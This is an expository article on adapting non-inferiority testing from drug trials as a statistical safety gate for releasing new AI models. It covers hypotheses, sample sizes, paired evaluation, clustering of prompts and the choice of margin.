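# Non-inferiority testing of new AI models against a reference model as a safety gate

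## What a non-inferiority comparison is and why it suits model releases

A non-inferiority comparison is a statistical test of whether something new is at most slightly worse than something established, where "slightly" is a numerical margin chosen before anyone sees the results. Medical researchers developed the method for trials of drugs and other treatments. It can also serve as a release rule for AI models. The developer compares a new model's safety with that of the model already in use, and considers the new model's other improvements only if it passes this test.

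The simplest way to test whether a drug works is to give it to some patients and a placebo to others. That is hard to defend when an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible injury, because the placebo group would go without it. This is the usual reason for a non-inferiority design, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance to drug makers, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). Placebos remain acceptable when patients risk only discomfort and know what they are agreeing to, and occasionally when the standard therapy is so toxic that many patients refuse it. Otherwise, researchers give the second group the existing treatment, called the active comparator.

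A new treatment that might be slightly less effective than the existing one is still worth having if it has other advantages. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011), an introduction to non-inferiority testing, mentions fewer side effects, better quality of life and easier dosing.

A recent gonorrhoea trial has all of these ingredients. The bacterium has developed resistance to every class of antibiotic used against it, and injected ceftriaxone is the last drug that doctors can still give on its own as a first choice. Luckey, Balasegaram and colleagues (2026), in *Zoliflodacin versus ceftriaxone plus azithromycin for treatment of uncomplicated urogenital gonorrhoea*, compared a single oral dose of zoliflodacin, a new drug that attacks the bacterium at a different point, with ceftriaxone plus oral azithromycin. They randomised 930 patients, two to zoliflodacin for every one to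 the standard treatment. In the main analysis, zoliflodacin cured 460 of 506 patients (90.9%) and the standard treatment cured 229 of 238 (96.2%). The estimated gap was 5.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 8.6, and the protocol allowed anything below 12. Zoliflodacin therefore passed, even though the same data indicate that it cures somewhat fewer people. The FDA approved it on 12 December 2025 (CIDRAP, *FDA approves 2 new oral gonorrhea antibiotics*).

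### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

A superiority trial tests whether a new treatment is better than what the other group receives. For example, a painkiller succeeds against a placebo if its users report less pain than the placebo group, by more than chance would explain.

An equivalence trial is designed to show that two treatments differ by no more than a set margin in either direction. Makers of generic drugs need this result because a copy should act on the body as the original does, and it fails if it acts too strongly or too weakly.

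Non-inferiority is one-sided. The new treatment may be better by any amount, but it must not be worse by more than the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest worsening the researchers will accept. Schumi and Wittes give the example of a drug to prevent tuberculosis. Researchers might accept slightly less protection in exchange for a simpler dosing schedule, and they would be delighted if the new drug protected better.

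Finding no significant difference in a superiority trial is a much weaker result than non-inferiority, although people often confuse the two. Axelsson (2025) points out in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that a small or noisy trial can easily miss a real difference. A non-inferiority test therefore starts from the assumption that the new model is unacceptably worse than the reference model. The new model passes only if the data rule this out at a stated confidence level, so it fails if the data are inconclusive.

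The design also assumes that the new treatment offers some advantage. *Pragmatic Trial Design to Compare Real-world Effectiveness of Different Treatments*, a European consensus on trials in inflammatory bowel disease, calls a non-inferiority trial unethical if the new therapy is not expected to be cheaper, more convenient or safer. But *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes of Randomized Noninferiority Trials*, a review of cancer drug trials, found an adequate justification in 14 trials, most often that a pill would replace an injection, and none in another nine. Industry alone paid for eight of those nine. According to *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, one motive for running a non-inferiority trial is that a superiority trial would be too likely to fail, but this does not benefit the patients who take part.

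### From a drug trial to a model release

The logic of non-inferiority testing applies beyond drugs. Axelsson's examples include testing online psychotherapy against face-to-face sessions, and interval training against longer continuous exercise. The parts of the comparison carry over to AI models as follows.

| Part of the design | In the gonorrhoea trial | In a model release |
|---|---|---|
| New treatment | Zoliflodacin, one oral dose | The candidate: the new model proposed for release |
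| Active comparator | Ceftriaxone injection plus oral azithromycin | The reference model, usually the version now in use |
| Patients | People with gonorrhoea at 17 clinics | Test prompts or whole conversations |
| Outcome | Share of patients cured | Harm rate: the share of test prompts that draw a response judged harmful |
| Margin | 12 percentage points fewer cures | The largest rise in the harm rate that the developer accepts |
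| Other advantages | No injection, a new point of attack | Helpfulness: better answers, new abilities, fewer needless refusals |

The AI version has a practical advantage because a developer can put the same prompt to both models and compare the responses directly, whereas each patient in the trial took only one treatment.

To use a non-inferiority comparison as a release gate, the developer chooses the reference model, the harms to measure and the margin before testing. It then tests both models and checks whether the evidence shows that the candidate's safety is no more than the margin below the reference model's. If so, the developer can go on to weigh the candidate's gains in helpfulness. Otherwise, the old model stays in service, whether the candidate is really more harmful or the test was too small to tell.

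Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response to 2.0% of the test prompts and the developer has set a margin of half a percentage point. A candidate with a true harm rate of 2.2% is within the margin and can pass, given enough test data. The gate should stop a candidate with a true rate of 2.8%, even if it is much better at programming. If that candidate passes the test by chance and is released, this is a false release, and the gate is meant to keep such errors rare.

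A non-inferiority test suits model releases better than a superiority or equivalence test. A superiority test would block every candidate that is exactly as safe as its predecessor, even though most model updates aim to improve something other than safety. An equivalence test would reject a candidate for being much safer. A developer could also combine safety and helpfulness into a single weighted score, but then a large enough gain in helpfulness could offset almost any rise in harm. Under a non-inferiority gate, helpfulness cannot make up for failing the safety test, but it can give the developer a reason to accept the small worsening that the margin allows. A candidate with no gains gives no such reason, much like the cancer drugs that had no advantage over the standard treatment.

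Passing the test does not oblige anyone to release the candidate. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), clearing the margin does not automatically lead to a favourable decision on a drug's benefits and risks. In gonorrhoea treatment, for example, the older antibiotic ertapenem had also proved non-inferior to ceftriaxone, as Luckey and colleagues recount, but it caused more adverse events, and there are good reasons to save it for serious infections that are difficult to treat.

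A new AI model is more likely than a new drug to replace its predecessor for every user, so its developer has less justification for a wide non-inferiority margin. In *Exploring different objectives in non-inferiority trials*, Tweed, Quartagno and colleagues (2024) distinguish trials that offer a new treatment as an alternative to the current one from trials that offer it as a replacement, and they find that most aim only to offer an alternative. Doctors can then keep prescribing the old drug to patients who do better on it.

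The comparison also requires good evidence that the reference model is safe, because two untested models with similar harm rates may both be unsafe. Axelsson makes the same point about treatments, where similarity to the comparator is informative only if there is already good evidence for the comparator.

### Partial precedents in software and machine learning

Using the rule as a safety gate for AI models is a proposed adaptation. It is not an established practice at AI companies, but people who test software and machine-learning systems already use or recommend several of its parts.

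The closest rule in commercial use is Spotify's. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify decides whether to ship a change after testing it on a random share of its users. The core of the rule is that at least one "success metric" must improve and every "guardrail metric" must be non-inferior. In their example, a change meant to increase music listening must not reduce podcast listening by more than the margin. They compare success metrics to the efficacy outcomes of a clinical trial and guardrail metrics to its safety outcomes. A model gate would need the same structure, but the stakes differ because a drop in podcast listening does not injure anyone.

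Machine-learning researchers have started to apply non-inferiority tests to models. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) sets out a test that compares a candidate with a reference model on the same data, for situations where the candidate is cheaper, simpler or easier to interpret. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) follows the same order as the gate, crediting a method for saving computing time or human review only if its results are non-inferior, with a margin of two percentage points for accuracy. Both papers concern the quality of predictions rather than harmful responses.

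The closest match is a proposal by Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. They divide a model's work into "slices", such as tasks, languages or groups of customers, and set a maximum acceptable loss for each before the final test. The new model is released only if the test shows that no slice has exceeded its limit. Otherwise, the old model is kept unchanged. The evidence for the procedure is still limited. It kept harmful releases rare in simulations, but on a small public dataset of digits it kept the old model in every run because there were too few test data to certify any update. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish a benefit for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on.

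Other work compares model versions without a formal non-inferiority test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that a company rerun a frozen set of test cases whenever the underlying language model changes, and check for new factual errors, weakened refusals or leaks of sensitive data before accepting the update or rolling it back. Finding none of these problems does not show that any damage is below a margin. Demand for comparisons like these seems to be growing. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes safety evaluation as increasingly about deciding which candidate is safer for a particular language or sector, and deciding again when models change.

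### Two differences from drug trials

Most non-inferiority drug trials check that a new drug is not unacceptably less effective than an existing one, and the new drug's benefit is often that it is gentler or easier to take. A model gate instead checks that a new model is not unacceptably less safe than the reference model, and the benefit is greater usefulness. The FDA's guidance covers only effectiveness and explicitly gives no recommendations on using the design to evaluate safety. The European draft lists "non-inferior safety" as a separate aim, meaning that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount.

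Medicine has run large trials of this kind. After the painkiller rofecoxib left the US market in 2004 over heart risks, the FDA required a safety trial of a related drug, celecoxib. *NSAID choice* (Reed and Nissen, 2019) describes the resulting trial, which compared celecoxib with two older painkillers, ibuprofen and naproxen, in 24,081 arthritis patients. The FDA also required makers of diabetes drugs to rule out a rise of 30% or more in the risk of major cardiovascular events, according to *DPP-4 inhibitors and GLP-1RAs*. Most of the diabetes trials used a placebo group. The celecoxib trial is a better template for a release gate because it compared celecoxib with drugs already in wide use.

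Because of this reversal, the margin in a safety gate is the amount of extra harm the developer is prepared to cause, whereas in an effectiveness trial it is the amount of benefit patients might forgo. If the test prompts mirrored real use, the hypothetical half-point margin above would allow up to 5,000 more harmful responses per million.

Models also change far more often than drugs do. Zoliflodacin is the first new antibiotic in decades developed exclusively for gonorrhoea, according to its sponsor, GARDP (2025), and six years passed between the first patient's enrolment and approval. By contrast, *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) covers more than 20 internal releases of one language-model application in four weeks. Those were new builds of software around a model, and the models themselves change less often, but even a few model releases a year would mean many more comparisons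 than a drug class normally sees. Each comparison permits a small loss, and if each new model becomes the reference for the next, the losses can add up, which drug researchers call biocreep.

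## How the test works and how much evidence it needs

Let d be the candidate's true harm rate minus the reference model's, so a positive d means the candidate is more harmful, and let m be the non-inferiority margin. A developer can only estimate d from a finite set of prompts, and a different set would give a somewhat different estimate. The test is a rule for deciding whether the estimate is good enough to justify a release.

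### The hypotheses and the pass rule

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until the data make it implausible. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that d is at or above m, meaning that the candidate is unacceptably worse. The alternative is that d is below m. The developer calculates a confidence interval, the range of values for d that fit the data reasonably well. The candidate passes only if the upper limit is below m.

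With the usual 95% interval, a candidate whose true d equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, and a more harmful one has a smaller chance. The figure is half of 5% because only an interval that lies too low can cause a false release.

Schumi and Wittes call this null hypothesis backwards because a null hypothesis normally states that there is no difference. They also point out that the margin matters more than the hoped-for improvement in a superiority trial. The result of a non-inferiority test depends directly on m, while the hoped-for improvement helps researchers choose the number of patients and then plays no formal part in the analysis.

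Under this null hypothesis, a developer must show that the candidate is non-inferior before releasing it. If developers instead released every candidate unless the data showed a statistically significant rise in harm, the easiest way to get a candidate released would be to run a small test, because small tests produce wide intervals that usually include zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat "no detected harm" and non-inferiority as separate release rules, and only the non-inferiority rule can limit how often an unsafe model is released.

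### A worked example

Suppose a developer sends 500 prompts to each model and accepts a rate of harmful responses at most one percentage point higher than the reference model's. The reference model gives 10 harmful responses (2.0%) and the candidate gives 16 (3.2%), so the estimate of d is 1.2 points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary between sets of prompts, is √[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.032 × 0.968) / 500], or about 1.0 point. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −0.8 to 3.2 points.

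The candidate fails because the upper limit of the interval is far above one point. The interval also includes zero, so the developer could truthfully report that it found no significant worsening. These data are compatible with a candidate slightly safer than the reference model and with one more than twice as harmful.

Now suppose the developer uses 5,000 prompts per model and counts 100 harmful responses from the reference model and 105 from the candidate. The estimate of d is 0.1 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 0.7. The candidate passes, but it would fail if the margin were half a point.

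A safe candidate is also more likely to pass the larger test. If both models have a true harm rate of 2%, the candidate has about a 20% chance of passing with 500 prompts per model and about a 95% chance with 5,000.

Schumi and Wittes list five possible outcomes of a non-inferiority comparison. With a margin of one point, they look like this for a model release:

| 95% interval for d, in points | What the data support | Result |
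|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to −0.3 | The candidate is safer | Pass |
| −0.5 to 0.7 | Any worsening is smaller than the margin | Pass |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | The candidate is more harmful, but by less than the margin | Pass |
| −0.8 to 3.2 | Nothing definite | Fail |
| 0.4 to 2.6 | The candidate is more harmful, possibly by more than the margin | Fail |

Failing the test therefore does not show that the candidate is worse. A candidate can also pass while being measurably less safe, as with an interval of 0.2 to 0.8. This resembles the zoliflodacin result, where the new drug was measurably less effective but still non-inferior. If the whole interval lies below zero, the developer can also claim that the candidate is safer. Schumi and Wittes explain that this claim needs no statistical correction if the non-inferiority test comes first.

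### How many prompts the test needs

The developer can work out in advance how many prompts the test needs. To pass, the estimate of d must be at least 1.96 standard errors below m. The estimate varies around the true d, and 90% of the time it is at most 1.28 standard errors above it. A candidate therefore has a 90% chance of passing if the true d is 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors below m. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test.

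If r is the reference model's harm rate, c is the candidate's and n is the number of prompts per model, the squared standard error is [r(1 − r) + c(1 − c)] / n. Solving for n gives:

**n = 3.24² × [r(1 − r) + c(1 − c)] / (m − d)²**

*Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives the same formula for medical devices. According to *Superiority and non-inferiority*, planners conventionally assume that the new treatment is exactly as good as the old one, which makes d zero. With both harm rates at 2% and a margin of one percentage point, n is 10.5 × 0.0392 / 0.0001, or about 4,100 prompts per model.

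The assumption that d is zero matters a great deal, as the half-point margin shows:

| Reference harm rate | Candidate's true harm rate | Margin | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1 point | 4,100 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.5 points | 16,500 |
| 2% | 2.2% | 0.5 points | 48,000 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.5 points | 8,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 42,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.01 points | 420,000 |

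Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts. With a half-point margin, a candidate with a true harm rate of 2.2% needs almost three times as many prompts as one at 2.0%, while a candidate slightly safer than 2.0% needs only half as many as the one at 2.0%. A developer with a limited testing budget therefore has a reason to make each candidate somewhat safer than its predecessor.

Testing for rare harms takes many prompts because most prompts produce no harmful response from either model. If the margin is half the harm rate, the developer needs enough prompts to collect a little over 80 harmful responses from each model, however rare the harm is. This takes about 4,100 prompts at a harm rate of 2% and about 420,000 at 0.02%.

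Expressing the margin as a ratio raises the required sample size further. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* gives the example of a trial that must rule out an increase in risk from 5% to 10%. The trial needs 400 patients per group if the margin is five percentage points, but 832 if the margin is a doubling of risk. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 4,100 prompts per model if the margin is one percentage point, and about 6,300 if it is a 50% relative increase.

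The formula also relies on an approximation that fails when there are very few harmful responses. The Chinese device principles restrict the formula to outcomes whose rates are not close to 0% or 100%. If a test yields only two or three harmful responses, the developer should use a method designed for small counts and should not expect the power to be exactly the planned 90%.

### Putting the same prompts to both models

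So far, the calculation has treated the two sets of responses as unrelated. In a paired evaluation, the developer gives both models the same prompts and analyses the difference on each one. A prompt scores +1 if only the candidate's response is harmful, −1 if only the reference model's is, and 0 if both or neither are. The average score estimates d.

Pairing helps because some prompts are likely to provoke a harmful response from any model, and others from none. Those prompts score zero and add no noise. If the models are equally safe overall, the variance of the scores is simply the share of prompts on which their outcomes differ. Calling that share s, the formula becomes:

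**n = 3.24² × s / m²**

If the two models' outcomes differ on 1% of prompts, a one-point margin requires about 1,050 prompts, a quarter of the earlier number. At a harm rate of 2%, each model would respond harmfully to about 21 prompts, and about 16 of those would be the same for both models.

That is a favourable assumption. If the two models' failures were unrelated, their outcomes would differ on about 3.9% of prompts and pairing would not reduce the number needed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared model pairs across many benchmarks and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score. In this example, the models would then differ on about 2% of prompts, and the test would need about 2,100 prompts. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar reduction in 40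 comparisons on a public leaderboard. Pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15, with the middle half of the comparisons between 1.6 and 2.75. Both studies measured correct answers, so they are only a rough guide to harmful ones, but they suggest that a developer should plan on pairing halving the number of prompts and not rely on a larger reduction.

A chat model can respond differently to the same prompt because it chooses its words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt five times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls this randomness). An AI judge classed every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The class changed at least once on 5–12% of prompts, depending on the model, at temperature 0,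 where there should be almost no randomness, and on 12–24% at temperature 1.

When one of five responses differs from the other four, two chosen at random differ 40% of the time. Larsen's figures therefore imply that two responses from the same model to the same prompt would be classified differently on at least 2% of prompts at temperature 0 and at least 5% at temperature 1. Some of these differences came from the judge, and there would be fewer if the only classes were harmful and harmless. Even so, a new model that differs from its predecessor on only 1% of prompts would be unusually consistent if the test set contains many borderline requests.

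A paired comparison can easily fail to show non-inferiority. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares code-writing models with compressed versions of themselves on 542 programming tasks, with a margin of three percentage points, or about 16 tasks. After correction for testing several model sizes, the compressed version was clearly non-inferior at 3 billion parameters (p < 0.001) but narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold at 1.5 and 7 billion (p = 0.051 for both). With one-sided error of 5% and no correction for multiple tests, 542 tasks give 90% power only if the two versions get different results on fewer than about 6% of tasks.

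Users of planning software can also end up with too few questions. In a common shortcut that Kotawala describes, they take the sample size for unpaired data from a standard calculator and multiply it by one minus the correlation between the models' scores. With three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala examined, this gives half the correct number. In one example, it gives 515 questions when the comparison needs 1,028.

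### Judging only the disagreements

Judging responses can cost far more than generating them, especially when people do the judging. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) presents a way to compare an old and a new model with as few human labels as possible. A label is the correct answer for one input, supplied by a person. The method applies to models whose outputs are either right or wrong, such as a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative.

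If both models give the same output for an input, they are both right or both wrong, so only inputs on which they disagree can contribute to the difference between their error rates. The error rates therefore cannot differ by more than the share of inputs on which the models disagree, and a developer can measure this share without knowing the correct answers.

The procedure has two tiers. In the label-free tier, the developer runs both models on the same live traffic and counts disagreements. Once the upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate falls below the tolerance (Balachandran's term for the margin), the new model passes without labels. A simplified calculation shows why this works. If two models agree on all of 370 randomly chosen inputs, then with 97.5% confidence they disagree on less than 1% of inputs overall, so their error rates differ by less than one percentage point.

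If the models disagree too often for this, the developer moves to the second tier and pays for labels on a random sample of the disagreements. Each labelled disagreement counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so one with a one-in-four chance counts four times. An automatic judge can steer the sampling towards suspicious cases. A poor judge wastes labels but does not invalidate the result, as long as the decision to label an input never depends on the correct answer. Labelling an input because a user complained about the response would break this condition.

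Developers also like to look at results as they come in and stop as soon as a candidate passes. If they use an ordinary confidence interval, checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first pass raises a nominal error rate of 2.5% to about 7%. Balachandran instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that are all valid simultaneously, so the developer can check continuously without raising the error rate above its limit. Kotawala estimates that testing of this kind requires about 2.15 times as many questions on one large benchmark. An extension of Balachandran's method divides a single error budget across a series of updates.

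In theory, the number of labels needed falls roughly in proportion to the disagreement rate. If the models disagree on 5% of inputs, the developer needs about a twentieth of the labels it would need without looking for disagreements. Balachandran proves that no other valid method can reduce the order of magnitude of the number of labels needed.

The experiments covered 715 pairs of classifiers for text, images and documents, and 70 pairs of small language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Balachandran replayed real data as streams of traffic. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of the 1,672 audits of benign updates finished without using any labels. In the 163 audits where the models disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, the median audit used 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the developer labelled every input. The method raised an alarm in 651 of 660 streams in which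 the new model was worse by at least two points, and gave no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

These savings do not carry over to most tests of chat safety. The theory excludes open-ended text that a judge must assess, and Balachandran leaves that case unsolved. Two chat models almost never write the same response word for word, so they would "disagree" on nearly every prompt and the developer would have to judge nearly everything. Comparing verdicts instead of text does not help if the judges are people, because the developer must first pay for all the verdicts. An AI judge could supply them cheaply, but two responses with the same automatic verdict may still differ in how harmful they are, so the argument that agreements contribute nothing no longer holds. The experiments also included no chat models updated by training on human preferences. The method is better suited to safety components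 with a fixed set of outputs, such as a filter that either blocks or allows a message.

### Related prompts and repeated answers

All the sample sizes above apply only if each prompt provides independent evidence. Prompts in safety test sets often don't, because the makers take one harmful request and translate it, reword it or insert it into several jailbreak templates, which are standard wrappers designed to get past a model's refusals. If the candidate is worse than the reference model on the original request, it is probably worse on many of the variants too, so a cluster of ten variants provides less information than ten unrelated requests.

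The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by the design effect, which Kotawala gives as 1 + (k − 1) × ICC. k is the average number of prompts in a cluster, and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how similar the paired differences within a cluster are. If a test set has ten variants of each request and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the paired example needs about 3,900 prompts instead of 1,050. At that ICC, 1,000 prompts made up of ten variants each of 100 requests provide about as much evidence as 270 independent prompts.

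Even a small correlation within clusters can greatly increase the number of questions needed if the clusters are large. Kotawala analysed MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and treated each subject as a cluster. For one pair of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, this raised the number of questions needed to establish the gap from 432 to 13,621, because the gap came mostly from a few subjects. The ICC was only 0.036, but the clusters had about 859 questions each. A safety test could have the same problem if a new model is worse than the reference mainly on one type of harm.

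Ignoring clusters makes the confidence interval too narrow, so the gate releases too many harmful models. Hong and colleagues simulated strongly related data in clusters of 100 to 300 observations. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored the clusters often contained the true value only 20–40% of the time. The problem was milder when only neighbouring observations were closely related. Intervals from their corrected method contained the true value close to 95% of the time throughout. Their sample-size formula for non-inferiority, which accounts for the clusters, gave 91.4% power against a planned 90%.

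*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports the same problem in tests of Anthropic's models. The correct standard error was about three times the naive one on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly twice the naive one on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages.

One remedy is to resample whole families of prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, calculates its confidence intervals this way. It draws original requests at random with replacement, keeps every translation and template of each request together, and recalculates the result. It repeats this procedure 2,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. For a release gate, the developer would recalculate the difference between the two models in each repetition.

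Ten responses to each of 500 prompts provide less evidence than one response to each of 5,000 prompts, because the extra responses give no information about requests missing from the test set. The developer should average each model's responses to each prompt and then compare the two models' averages. This can still make the test much more powerful because it reduces random variation in each model's results. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

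Averaging can reduce variance only so far, because the models' real differences from prompt to prompt remain. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get more consistent answers, since this changes the behaviour under test. A developer whose users will receive responses at temperature 1 should therefore measure harm at that temperature.

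Collecting more prompts and answers does not remove errors that come from the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that also reflect the choice of AI judge and prompt wording. In applications to safety and political ideology, the ordinary ones were 53–70% too small, so realistic intervals would be two to three times as wide. A paired test should avoid part of this problem, because a judge that is equally strict with both models does not affect the difference between them. The developer can check whether the result still depends on the judge by repeating the analysis with a different one.

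It can also compare the reference model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check, using two samples from the same model. Because the true difference is zero, about 95% of the intervals should contain zero. If far fewer do, the intervals are too narrow. This check can reveal problems with random responses or an erratic judge, but not a failure to account for clusters, because a model doesn't differ from itself and so related prompts have no real differences to share.

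## Choosing the margin

The earlier examples used margins of one point and half a point without justifying either. A margin needs justification because a wide enough one lets almost any candidate pass, however many prompts the developer runs. Drug regulators first estimate how much the comparator drug benefits patients, then decide how much of that benefit it would be acceptable to lose. The first step gives little guidance for AI models, so the margin has to come from a judgement about harm.

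### Two margins in drug regulation

The FDA distinguishes two margins, M1 and M2. M1 is the comparator's whole effect over a placebo, so a new drug that falls short of the comparator by less than M1 is still better than a placebo. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect, and it is usually the margin a trial has to meet. M2 can't be larger than M1, because a drug that lost more than the comparator's whole effect would be worse than a placebo.

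Most non-inferiority trials have no placebo group, so researchers estimate M1 from older trials and deliberately take a low figure. For example, in pooled placebo-controlled trials, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase reduced deaths among heart attack patients by 2.6 percentage points. The FDA used the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 2.1 points, as M1. It then decided that a new clot-dissolving drug could lose at most half of this benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. A trial of reteplase ruled out a rise in deaths of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase, and the drug reached the market.

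Missing M1 is more serious than missing M2. A trial that cannot rule out a loss of M1 gives no assurance that the new drug works at all. The FDA may still accept a drug that narrowly misses M2, for example if the trial rules out a loss of 52% of the benefit when the plan was 50%.

The main objection to M2 came from EFSPI, the European federation of drug industry statisticians. In its *Comments on Draft FDA “Guidance for Industry”*, EFSPI argued that M2 creates a double standard. A drug tested against a placebo only has to beat the placebo, while a drug tested against an existing treatment must also preserve part of that treatment's effect. EFSPI argued that if patients need this protection because a good treatment exists, it should apply to every trial design. It also called the choice of M2 subjective and predicted that companies with different advisers would choose different values. It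 proposed requiring only M1, reduced where necessary to allow for weak historical evidence.

The FDA kept M2 for the same ethical reason that rules out a placebo, since a new drug that loses most of the existing treatment's benefit would also deny patients that benefit. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the 2016 version does not redefine M2, although vagueness had been one of the industry's central complaints.

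The complaint about a double standard is weak for a model release, because the gate is meant to preserve safety that users already have. But no formula determines how many extra harmful responses are acceptable for a given harm, so the complaint about subjectivity applies fully.

### Fixed margins and the synthesis method

Even M1 depends on the statistical method. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, illustrate this with a comparison of two lung-cancer drugs, pemetrexed and the older docetaxel. The historical evidence for docetaxel was a single placebo-controlled trial, in which patients on the placebo died at an estimated 1.78 times the rate of patients on docetaxel. The 95% confidence interval for this hazard ratio ran from 1.14 to 2.86, so the true figure could have been as low as 1.14.

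Everson-Stewart and Emerson state the margin as docetaxel's death rate divided by pemetrexed's. A value below 1 means pemetrexed is worse, and a margin closer to 1 is stricter. Using the estimate of 1.78 without discounting it gives a margin of 1/1.78 = 0.56, which is far too lenient if docetaxel's real benefit is much smaller.

The fixed-margin method guards against this by using the cautious end of the historical interval, 1.14, which gives a margin of 1/1.14 = 0.88. Statisticians call this the 95–95 method because it uses one 95% interval to set the margin and another to test the new drug against it. To also preserve half of docetaxel's benefit, the researchers take the square root of 0.88, since ratios combine by multiplication. This gives a margin of 0.94.

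The synthesis method never sets a separate margin. It combines the old and new trials in a single calculation, using logarithms so that ratios can be added:

1. The logarithm of 1.78 is 0.577, and half of this is 0.288.
2. The standard error of the historical estimate is 0.23, so the standard error of half the benefit is 0.115.
3. The new trial was due to stop after 400 deaths, which gives a standard error of about 0.10.
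4. The combined standard error is √(0.115² + 0.10²), or about 0.152.
5. Pemetrexed passes if the logarithm of the observed ratio, plus 0.288, exceeds 1.96 × 0.152 = 0.299.

The observed ratio must therefore be at least 1.01. A trial with exactly that result would have a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.23, so the method implies a margin of 0.83.

| Method | Benefit to be preserved | Margin | Largest rise in the death rate allowed | Observed death rate needed to pass, relative to docetaxel |
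|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Half | 0.83 | 20% | 1% lower |
| Fixed margin (95–95) | Any | 0.88 | 14% | 6% lower |
| Fixed margin (95–95) | Half | 0.94 | 7% | 12% lower |

Under the strictest rule, pemetrexed would have to look 12% better than docetaxel to be declared non-inferior. This requirement follows from the limited evidence for docetaxel and the size of the new trial, not from how many extra deaths doctors would tolerate.

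The synthesis method is more lenient because it takes the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, while the fixed-margin method in effect adds the errors themselves. With errors of 0.23 and 0.10, the synthesis method gives 0.25 and the fixed-margin method gives 0.33. EFSPI preferred the synthesis method and considered the 95–95 method too conservative. The FDA recommends the fixed-margin method for showing that a drug works at all, partly because the extra caution allows for some change in the comparator's effect since the old trials, but it accepts the synthesis method for M2.

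A fixed margin is the better choice for a release gate. The synthesis method specifies only what fraction of the benefit to preserve, so nobody can judge in advance how much harm it permits. For this reason, under the EMA draft, a margin can be justified clinically only with the fixed-margin approach.

### How much protection margins give in practice

In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014), Gladstone and Vach collected the margins of 174 trials from two trial registers and four leading medical journals. In the 112 trials that counted successes and failures, the median margin was 10 percentage points. The comparator succeeded in 82% of patients on average, so a typical trial allowed the failure rate to rise from about 18% to 28%. In the 24 trials that measured survival or the time to another event, the median margin was a hazard ratio of 0.82,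 close to the most lenient of the three pemetrexed margins in the table.

They then asked how often a treatment that passes with such a margin is truly worse than the comparator. For each of the 174 trials, they simulated 10,000 trials of the same size with the same margin, each with a randomly drawn true effect for the new treatment. In their main scenario, 69% of new treatments were truly worse, though usually by a small amount. Among the simulated treatments that passed, a median of 56% were truly worse, and for 64% of the original trials, more than half were.

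Gladstone and Vach's figure of 56% is not an error rate, because it includes treatments that are worse by less than the margin, which are supposed to pass. The figure also depends heavily on their assumption that 69% of new treatments are worse to begin with. If only half were, an average of 36% of those that passed would be worse. They concede that the evidence from real trials, where the average difference is close to zero, fits this more optimistic scenario better. They chose the more pessimistic one because researchers cannot count on everyone else in their field to select good treatments for testing.

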